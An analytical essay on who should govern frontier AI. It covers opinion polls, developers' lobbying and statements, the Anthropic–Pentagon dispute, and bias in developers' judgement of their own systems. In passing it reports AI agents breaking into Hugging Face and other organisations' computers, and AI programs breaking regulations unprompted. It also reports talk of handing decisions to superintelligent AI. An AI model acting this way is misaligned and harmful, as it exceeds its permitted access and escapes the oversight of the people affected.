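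The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and a much larger sample of the public in 2024, and published the results in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Similar shares of both groups also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

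In Pew's survey, too, experts' views differed by employer. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey of mostly academics will therefore tend to understate how much people in the industry trust it to govern itself.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers that covered which institutions they trusted to manage AI in the public interest. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations and low trust in national militaries, whereas Americans in a 2018 survey trusted the US military more than most other bodies. The list of institutions included companies, governments and other organisations but not the public itself, so the survey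 cannot show whether researchers would have trusted a citizens' assembly.

### What the public wants from regulation

Most Americans want more control over AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would require companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% would not. It also reports that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, just before Trump and the companies announced the Accord, so the answers were not a reaction to it.

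In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and another 47% chose to slow down. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

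Most Democrats and Republicans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, and that 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive group, but a university survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, found a very similar figure, with 65% thinking the government had done too little. British opinion is similar, with 66% in King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* supporting close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation.

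People are less sure who should regulate AI. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. But a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, described in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), found that 74% of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

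These answers are compatible if people want elected politicians to delegate defined decisions to a body of experts that the industry does not control. They count strongly against letting companies regulate themselves, and somewhat against the idea that most people want to make the decisions personally.

### Whether people want to take part

Few polls ask about public participation in governing AI, and those that do often word the question in a way that makes it easy to say yes. In September, Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, launched an organisation that commissioned one such poll. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. Hardly anyone would choose billionaires over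 the public, so a fairer question would also have offered Congress, a regulator and independent scientists. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

Opinium polled 2,050 adults in Britain for the innovation charity Nesta in November 2025. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that many wanted a greater public voice in decisions about public-sector AI. This is mostly downstream participation, since it concerns how hospitals, schools and councils use AI.

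Other surveys suggest that people want their values to count but don't want to displace scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans how attention should be divided in public debates about AI policy, and on average they gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values. In Ipsos' 2025 British survey, *Views on scientists and researchers*, only 21% agreed that scientists know best what is good for us, 26% disagreed, and about half took neither side. Both results fit Dewey's distinction between the person who wears the shoe and the person who mends it.

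Political scientists have long disagreed about whether people want more participation. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans dislike politics and would rather leave decisions to people who don't stand to gain from them. In their view, Americans ask for a bigger role mainly because they suspect that politicians are serving themselves. In 2010 Michael Neblo and colleagues replied that many people avoid politics because they dislike how it is currently practiced, and that those who take little part in party politics are often the most willing to deliberate.

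If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, the 74% who distrust AI executives might be satisfied with an honest regulator and never want to attend an assembly, whereas Neblo's theory predicts that many of them would attend if given a good invitation. The polls on AI can't show which theory is right, because they measure distrust and support for rules, which both theories predict.

How people respond to invitations is a better guide than polling to whether they would take part, though still a poor one. Fewer than 1% of the people Taiwan's government texted about its assembly sent a valid reply. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate change in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered, or roughly 6%. People ignore unexpected messages for many reasons, and an assembly needs only about a hundred members. But most people evidently won't give up their weekends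 when first asked, even if they tell pollsters that the public should decide.

Some people may also not ask for a public role because they think one is impossible. Respondents to an earlier British survey, described in *'Scary Robots'*, felt that they had no control over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies and government.

### How much uninformed answers should count

In the same British survey, 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. More people have used AI since then, but few could explain what a safety evaluation involves. People also answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. In a survey published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

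GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that wording can change the result even when the subject is real. Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" makes a halt sound temporary. A respondent might imagine a few months of testing, but researchers do not know when, or whether, they will be able to evaluate the most powerful systems reliably. Support for a halt that might last ten years could be much lower.

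Poll respondents can also support aims that a regulator may have to choose between. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. The poll doesn't show which they would choose if safety and staying ahead of China conflicted.

One remedy is to make people choose between policies. For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters pairs of options in June 2026, along with arguments against regulating. Support for rules held up. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

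Another remedy is to brief respondents before asking them about policy, as the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland does. Its AI questionnaire explains, for example, that some programs have broken regulations without being told to. Briefing people this way costs far less than an assembly, but whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the answers, and respondents can't question a witness or argue with one another.

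In Taiwan's assembly, discussion barely changed support for heavy fines on platforms but greatly reduced support for compulsory disclosure of algorithms. A poll taken beforehand would have shown majority support for both, but not which majority would last.

Uninformed answers still matter. A person who thinks AI means robots can sensibly say that she does not want to bear a risk for somebody else's profit. Her view on that question of values should carry much more weight than her view on whether a particular test is adequate. Polls are therefore good evidence that the public rejects unregulated development, but poor evidence of which rules it would choose after thinking about them.

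### How far surveys predict resistance

The surveys give modest support to the claim that developers would resist broad public participation. Many AI researchers think the public understands too little, and they would exclude it from decisions about what to build. Researchers in firms are more dismissive of public worry than academics are. Many of them would probably oppose a proposal to let citizens set research priorities.

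Resistance to a downstream role seems much less likely. Public Voices in AI, the wider project that includes the UCL survey, presented its findings to AI researchers, developers and decision-makers in 2025. According to a session description from UKAIRS, a British AI research conference, the project reported "an enormous appetite" among them for involving the public. People who attend events about public involvement are likely to favour it, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that opposition is not universal.

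Survey answers also don't commit researchers to act on them. A researcher who prefers downstream participation may do nothing to stop a law that goes further, and one who welcomes public involvement may change her mind if a citizens' jury delays her project. Most researchers don't control what their employers do. Executives decide whether to lobby against a law, and almost none of them can have been in a sample of people who write research papers. Interviews inside AI companies and the statement that employees signed in 2026 are more relevant evidence.

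The UCL answers are also dated. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Even then, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. The researchers answered in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several developers called for a slowdown. Some who thought then that the public worried too much may have changed their minds.

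## What developers have said and done about a public role

Lobbying against a law, or losing a contract over a principle, is better evidence of a company's priorities than its researchers' answers to a questionnaire. But no government has yet let the public make a binding decision about a frontier model, so no developer has had to accept or fight one. The available evidence is about weaker forms of democratic input: consultation inside companies, laws from elected legislatures, and demands from an elected president's officials.

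### Why developers might resist

Developers might resist broad participation because it would move some decisions to people who would often decide differently, since most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down. Developers have the money, knowledge and political contacts to weaken or delay such a change, and could probably prevent it if they wanted to. Whether they want to depends on their motives, and at least four are plausible.

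Developers have an obvious commercial reason to resist a public role, because a developer loses sales when a public decision delays its model. They may also fear that if they slow down, a less careful company or country will take the lead. Some may doubt that the public is competent to decide. People who have spent ten years building something may also be attached to it and not want to ask whether it should exist.

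These motives predict different responses to the same proposal:

| Proposal | Commercial interest | Fear of losing a race | Doubt about the public | Attachment to the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A speed limit on one developer | Resist | Resist | Accept if experts set it | Accept if work continues |
| The same limit on all developers worldwide | Accept if it protects a lead | Accept | Accept if experts set it | Accept if work continues |
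| Strict supervision by independent experts | Resist if it costs sales | Accept if rivals face it too | Accept | Accept |
| A citizens' assembly with a binding say on pace | Resist if it may cost sales | Accept if it binds rivals too | Resist | Accept unless it may stop the work |
| A national vote on whether to build AGI | Resist | Resist, since rivals abroad could continue | Resist | Resist |

One person can have all four motives, and a company employs thousands of people. The last row shows that we could learn almost nothing about a developer's motives from its opposition to a national vote on AGI, but the middle rows are more informative.

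### Interviews inside AI companies

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people about public participation in commercial AI, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts. The interviewees generally approved of participation. Some considered it an obligation, and one thought it should be good business, because a company that listens to people builds products they want. But most could say little about what their own companies did. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose specialists over members of the public.

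The interviewees described several obstacles:

- Participation takes time and money, and few AI staff have the skills to run it. One interviewee was interested in doing more but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies did not reward employees who took it on.
- Staff worried about exploiting participants, and about "participation washing", which means using consultation to make a company look responsible.
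- Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, since it might help competitors or attract bad publicity.
- People can comment usefully on a product with a definite purpose. It is much harder to ask them about a general-purpose model that might be used for almost anything.

Companies mostly neglected public participation rather than opposing it, because they didn't want to pay for something that brought in no revenue. But one interviewee at a large company described an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants gained no power to make decisions.

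The study is small and doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear how many were frontier developers. The researchers also chose people who were already interested in participatory or responsible AI, or whom they knew through the industry. These people's colleagues probably cared less about involving the public. Most of the interviewees thought regulation could encourage companies to do so, and two suggested copying the American process for approving medical devices, which involves patients.

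The interviews are also old; ChatGPT came out halfway through them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid for public deliberation on how models should behave.

### The employees' request for a way to slow down

By 2026 many more employees were asking for outside limits on the pace of development, though not for changes to who decides. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

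The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not ask anyone to do so yet. Having that option might require, for example, a reliable way to check what a rival country's data centres are doing.

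This is close to what we would expect if developers feared losing a race. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Commercial interest does not obviously explain the request, because a working method of slowing AI could cost every signatory's employer money. But nobody had to give up anything to sign in July, and the proposed tools may take years to develop.

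The statement hardly mentions the public. It lists "society at large", alongside industry and government, among the groups that may need more time. The signatories do not say who would decide when to use the tools, how much danger would justify using them, or whether voters or legislatures would have a say. This may be because a three-paragraph statement has to suit more than a thousand people who disagree about politics, and asking an elected government for help is already a request for some democratic authority. Still, officials and company scientists could carry out everything the signatories asked for without consulting anyone else.

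On *Thinking in Public*, her blog about the politics of AI, Virginia Dignum titled her response "Pacing is not direction". The distinction matters for upstream participation because a country could halve the speed of AI development and still get systems designed to replace workers, even if most of its people would have preferred systems designed to help workers. A slower pace would give the public time to express that preference but would not oblige anyone to ask for it.

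### Dario Amodei on democratic control

Amodei has said more about democracy than the other chief executives. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman to make decisions that would change society. Amodei answered, "No one," and added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, which was one reason he favoured regulation. The clip circulated again in November 2026.

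Amodei's doubts about public institutions mostly concern their speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) compares legislatures to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He accepts that governments often have good reasons to be slow. But he thinks that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He does not argue that voters would understand too little, unlike the many AI researchers who hold the deficit model.

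In September he called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
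3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls the second step "democratic coordination", but "democratic" refers to where the companies are based, and voters have no special part in it. He does write that a slower pace would allow more time for "necessary public deliberations", and that society must have a say in how the technology "is used", which, taken literally, gives the public a role after the technology is built.

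Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. A common speed limit would tend to protect whoever is ahead, but a sincere person who was ahead might propose the same limit, so Amodei's motive cannot be inferred from the proposal alone. A better test would be whether he would support a limit that made Anthropic lose its lead.

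Anthropic has declined to pause development on its own. In a statement quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company said that a pause by one developer would change the front-runner but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". That is correct, but creating such a process does not require a pause. A citizens' assembly costs €1.8 million on average, and any frontier developer could offer that sum to an independent organiser now.

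The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further towards binding rules. It proposes principles for AI legislation that would also bind Anthropic, and describes what the company has already done voluntarily to follow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

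Later that month Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in some circumstances should. Amodei replied that rule by AI would be a "terrible idea" and that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. He was writing about government by machines, but the same principle applies to executives who make society's decisions because Congress is too slow, since they also put efficiency before legitimacy.

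The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. Lovely says Amodei has already made that decision for everyone and offers the public, at most, some influence over the details. He cites a February podcast in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would hand the technology to the government, Amodei preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments and said it would be "the work of years".

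Lovely is right about the timing. Amodei has written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so oversight that takes years to arrange might begin after the most important decisions. Lovely's assumption that no public would vote to go ahead is less convincing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a majority of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems. The question did not mention replacing workers, which might have changed the answers, but the poll still makes the result of a referendum uncertain.

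### Sam Altman on access and risk

Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening". But in the same interview, he said he did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI, according to a long extract from Politico in Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026). He also rejected a world in which a single laboratory keeps the technology safe and decides how to share out the benefits, even if that would end hacks, scams and misuse. Anthropic replied that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026).

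This is a good argument against guardianship, but Altman's alternative is to let people use AI freely, which doesn't give them a say in how companies develop it. Customers can choose what to ask ChatGPT but not how much risk other customers may impose on them, and people who never use it may still lose their savings to a scam. Lovely makes a similar complaint about the phrase "democratizing AI", which in Silicon Valley often means making AI cheaper.

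Altman supported Anthropic's call for slower development on the day Amodei published it, although Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, later presented his interview as pushing back against it. The two men differ more over regulation, but that gap has narrowed. OpenAI has endorsed state laws with stricter safety requirements than it used to support, and its lobbyists have backed a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

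### State laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt by a US state to regulate frontier models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would, among other things, remove a proposed state agency and the power to punish developers for poor precautions before any harm occurred. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe detailed methods. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits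 probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and did so regardless of how people used them.

Frontier developers' response to SB 1047 is the best evidence that they will fight a binding rule from elected representatives. But some of the bill's opponents did not sell AI models, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, who worried about its effects on academic research and on models that anyone can download. The developers may have had good arguments against the bill even if they opposed it out of self-interest.

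In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish their safety policies, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let developers comply by following federal or European rules, but it did not fight the final law as it had fought SB 1047. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which the state's governor had softened to resemble California's law. Both companies welcomed it.

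Developers' opposition faded as the laws became easier to obey. Most frontier developers already published safety policies, and a company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. This fits commercial interest well. OpenAI's more recent support for stricter laws fits less well, although by then its agents had broken into other organisations' computers and it had strong reasons to look cooperative.

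### Election spending

Developers and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. OpenAI itself did not contribute. The super PAC supports one light set of national rules in place of state laws.

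Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival organisation called Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. A group linked to Public First spent money to support Bores, but he lost. In Illinois, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First spent more than $1 million to support Valerie Foushee, a sitting congresswoman, who narrowly beat a challenger critical of data centres.

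A few primaries cannot show how much the money mattered, because these groups often support candidates who were likely to win anyway. The advertisements against Bores are more informative. They attacked his former job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for the immigration authorities, and hardly mentioned AI. The donors would presumably have talked about the RAISE Act if they had expected voters to dislike it. Instead they tried to influence AI policy by defeating the Act's sponsor, without involving the public in the debate over regulation.

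Anthropic has given $20 million to support candidates who want more regulation, which is unusual for a company and suggests its motive isn't simply commercial. But the money still gives Anthropic far more influence than any voter has over which safeguards the winners consider reasonable.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The hardest case to classify is a dispute in which Anthropic refused an elected government's demand. Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use, and gave it until 27 February to agree.

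Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said its contract contained similar protections. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

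The government had a serious argument that decisions about military use belong to the elected president and the Congress that oversees the military, not to an unelected company like Anthropic. The law already limits surveillance, the department had its own policy on autonomous weapons, and officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either forbidden purpose. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its products may support, private companies would be making defence policy. Commanders also can't stop mid-operation to check whether a software company objects.

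Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Developers should be heard on reliability, which is a technical judgement, but whether the law should allow such surveillance is a question of value over which Anthropic's engineers have no special authority.

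But refusing to sell something is different from governing. The department was free to buy from another company, and immediately did. Anthropic claimed only the right to decline some of the army's business, whereas Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", is a good reply to a company that claims the right to command the army. Anthropic's position would be much weaker if it were the only company able to supply such a model, because its terms of service would then work like a law that nobody had passed. Neither Anthropic nor the department had asked the public, and Congress could have removed most of the difficulty by voting on both uses.

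The case is strong evidence against the theory that a frontier developer will always do whatever earns the most money, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic would welcome public control. An executive willing to defy the president on principle might also defy a citizens' assembly if he were equally sure it was wrong.

### Which motives fit the record

Commercial interest explains more of the developers' conduct than any other motive. It explains the neglect that Groves and colleagues found, the campaign against SB 1047, the easy acceptance of milder laws and most of what Leading the Future has done. It only partly explains the employees' statement, and it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's behaviour towards the Defense Department.

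Developers have repeatedly declined to slow down alone and have asked governments to slow everyone down, which is consistent with a fear of losing a race. But developers can easily claim this motive, because nobody has yet offered a worldwide limit that would show whether they mean it.

Executives express milder doubt about the public than the surveys suggested. They say that legislatures are slow, but rarely that ordinary people are incompetent. When they propose supervision, they choose evaluators, auditors and standards bodies. Executives who sincerely doubted the public would make the same choice, but experts are also the overseers a company can most easily hire, impress or outargue. Karpf expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to end up applying for jobs there.

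Attachment to the work is the hardest motive to observe. No frontier developer has proposed letting the public decide whether to build AGI, but the other three motives could explain that just as well. There is also some evidence against attachment, because people who could not bear to question their own work would not write what Amodei has written. He says developers must pursue AI's improvement of itself "very carefully, if at all", and he now wants a legal limit on its speed.

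Developers have invited several kinds of limit: outside evaluators, reporting duties, compulsory audits, a legal limit on the pace of development and an international agreement. Experts or governments would apply all of them. The record moderately supports the claim that developers would resist broad participation. The main evidence is that the largest companies fought the one demanding law that an American legislature has passed. Any developer could weaken the claim considerably by promising, before an independent citizens' assembly met, to follow its decision on a question whose answer might cost the company money, such as how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a model goes on sale.

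## Whether developers are impartial judges of their own systems

A developer can accept outside limits and still be a poor judge of whether its own model needs them. The concern is mostly about its judgement rather than its honesty, because people with a stake in an answer tend to find the arguments for it more convincing without noticing.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) that having a stake in a dispute can bias how people judge the evidence. They gave students the same evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, randomly assigned each to the motorcyclist's side or the driver's, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Students could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet those on the motorcyclist's side predicted much larger awards. The gap was much smaller when students learned which side they were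 on only after reading the evidence. These students had only a few dollars at stake, so engineers with millions at stake are probably also biased when they judge their own systems.

### Money, careers, recruitment and measurement

Kornbluh reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, each of them would lose over $5 million. Kornbluh is campaigning for regulation and gives no breakdown of the employees' wealth, but even a tenth of that loss would be a strong reason to hope a model passes its tests. Anthropic candidly warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". But the people who decide whether it has verified a model well enough are likely to be among those who would lose most from a delay.

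Career concerns can also affect developers' judgment. A safety researcher who blocks a release has to keep working with the colleagues who built the model, and only a handful of companies may want her skills. Academics face some of this pressure too, because the companies they might criticise are their students' likely employers. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

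Recruitment can bias a company's judgement even before its employees have a financial interest in its success. People who think AGI is impossible, or that nobody should build it, seldom apply to a company that is trying to build it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of the AI researchers they surveyed agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who believe AGI is inevitable may see little point in asking whether to build it.

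Recruitment doesn't always make a company complacent. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded Anthropic, which has attracted others with the same worry. But many of them also believe that a careful company has to remain among the leading AI developers, a belief their employer needs them to hold.

Bias in choosing what to measure is probably the hardest kind for outsiders to see. A developer can run every test carefully and publish all the results without testing for the harm its model is most likely to do. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with AI, such as misusing it or trusting it too much. Smaller shares concerned the technology itself or the companies behind it. Researchers who expect the danger to come from customers are likely to test what customers might do, and may pay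 less attention to what happens when a company runs thousands of agents on its own computers.

### The certainty trough

Even so, the engineers who build AI may not be the people most likely to be overconfident about it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls the idea that confidence rises with closeness to a technology an oversimplification. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built these systems knew which measurements were shaky. Officers and managers who relied on the systems, but had not built them, trusted the accuracy figures more. People further away, especially those who favoured a rival weapon, doubted the figures most. The title refers to the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

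In an AI company, executives, investors, sales staff and the officials they brief would have fewer doubts about a system than the engineers who build it. The OpenAI employees who warned managers that the company was not monitoring its models adequately fit this pattern well. If the pattern holds generally, the engineers' doubts are among the best evidence available, and the problem is that more confident people can overrule them.

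There is little evidence that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than others are. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that they are, but their reported results do not compare how sure people were about systems they had built with how sure others were. One result suggests the opposite, since researchers in firms, who are presumably closer to commercial models than academics are, more often thought that the public worries too much. The pattern does not always hold in other fields either. Some climate modellers grew attached to their models and trusted them more than nearby scientists who worked with observations did.

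### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the largest test of whether closeness to AI makes people complacent about it, experts gave higher estimates of the danger than outsiders did. The test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats to humanity or superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They forecast dozens of events, explained their reasons and were paid for persuading one another.

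The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. In a later project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

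These results are only weak evidence against the simplest version of the bias claim, because the experts were not a representative sample of people who build AI. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Recruitment may have biased this group towards people who are alarmed about AI, much as a company's recruitment favours people who want to build it.

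By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI's scores on tests and competitions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
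| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress by more. But the four AI outcomes are closely related, so the errors are more like one mistake than four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

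People who made better short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The experts' better record of forecasting AI test scores is therefore a reason to consult them about the next model's abilities, but only a weak reason to believe their 3% risk estimate over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Forecasts since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of 339 experts (people in the AI industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

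The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports no clear difference between its four groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. People in industry evidently do not expect a very different future from academics. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to detect a bias at frontier developers unless it is large.

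The heads of those companies expected much faster progress than the median panellist did. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk expected it to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. This looked like the certainty trough, with executives more confident than their staff, but also like salesmanship, since chief executives can raise money for their companies by predicting rapid progress.

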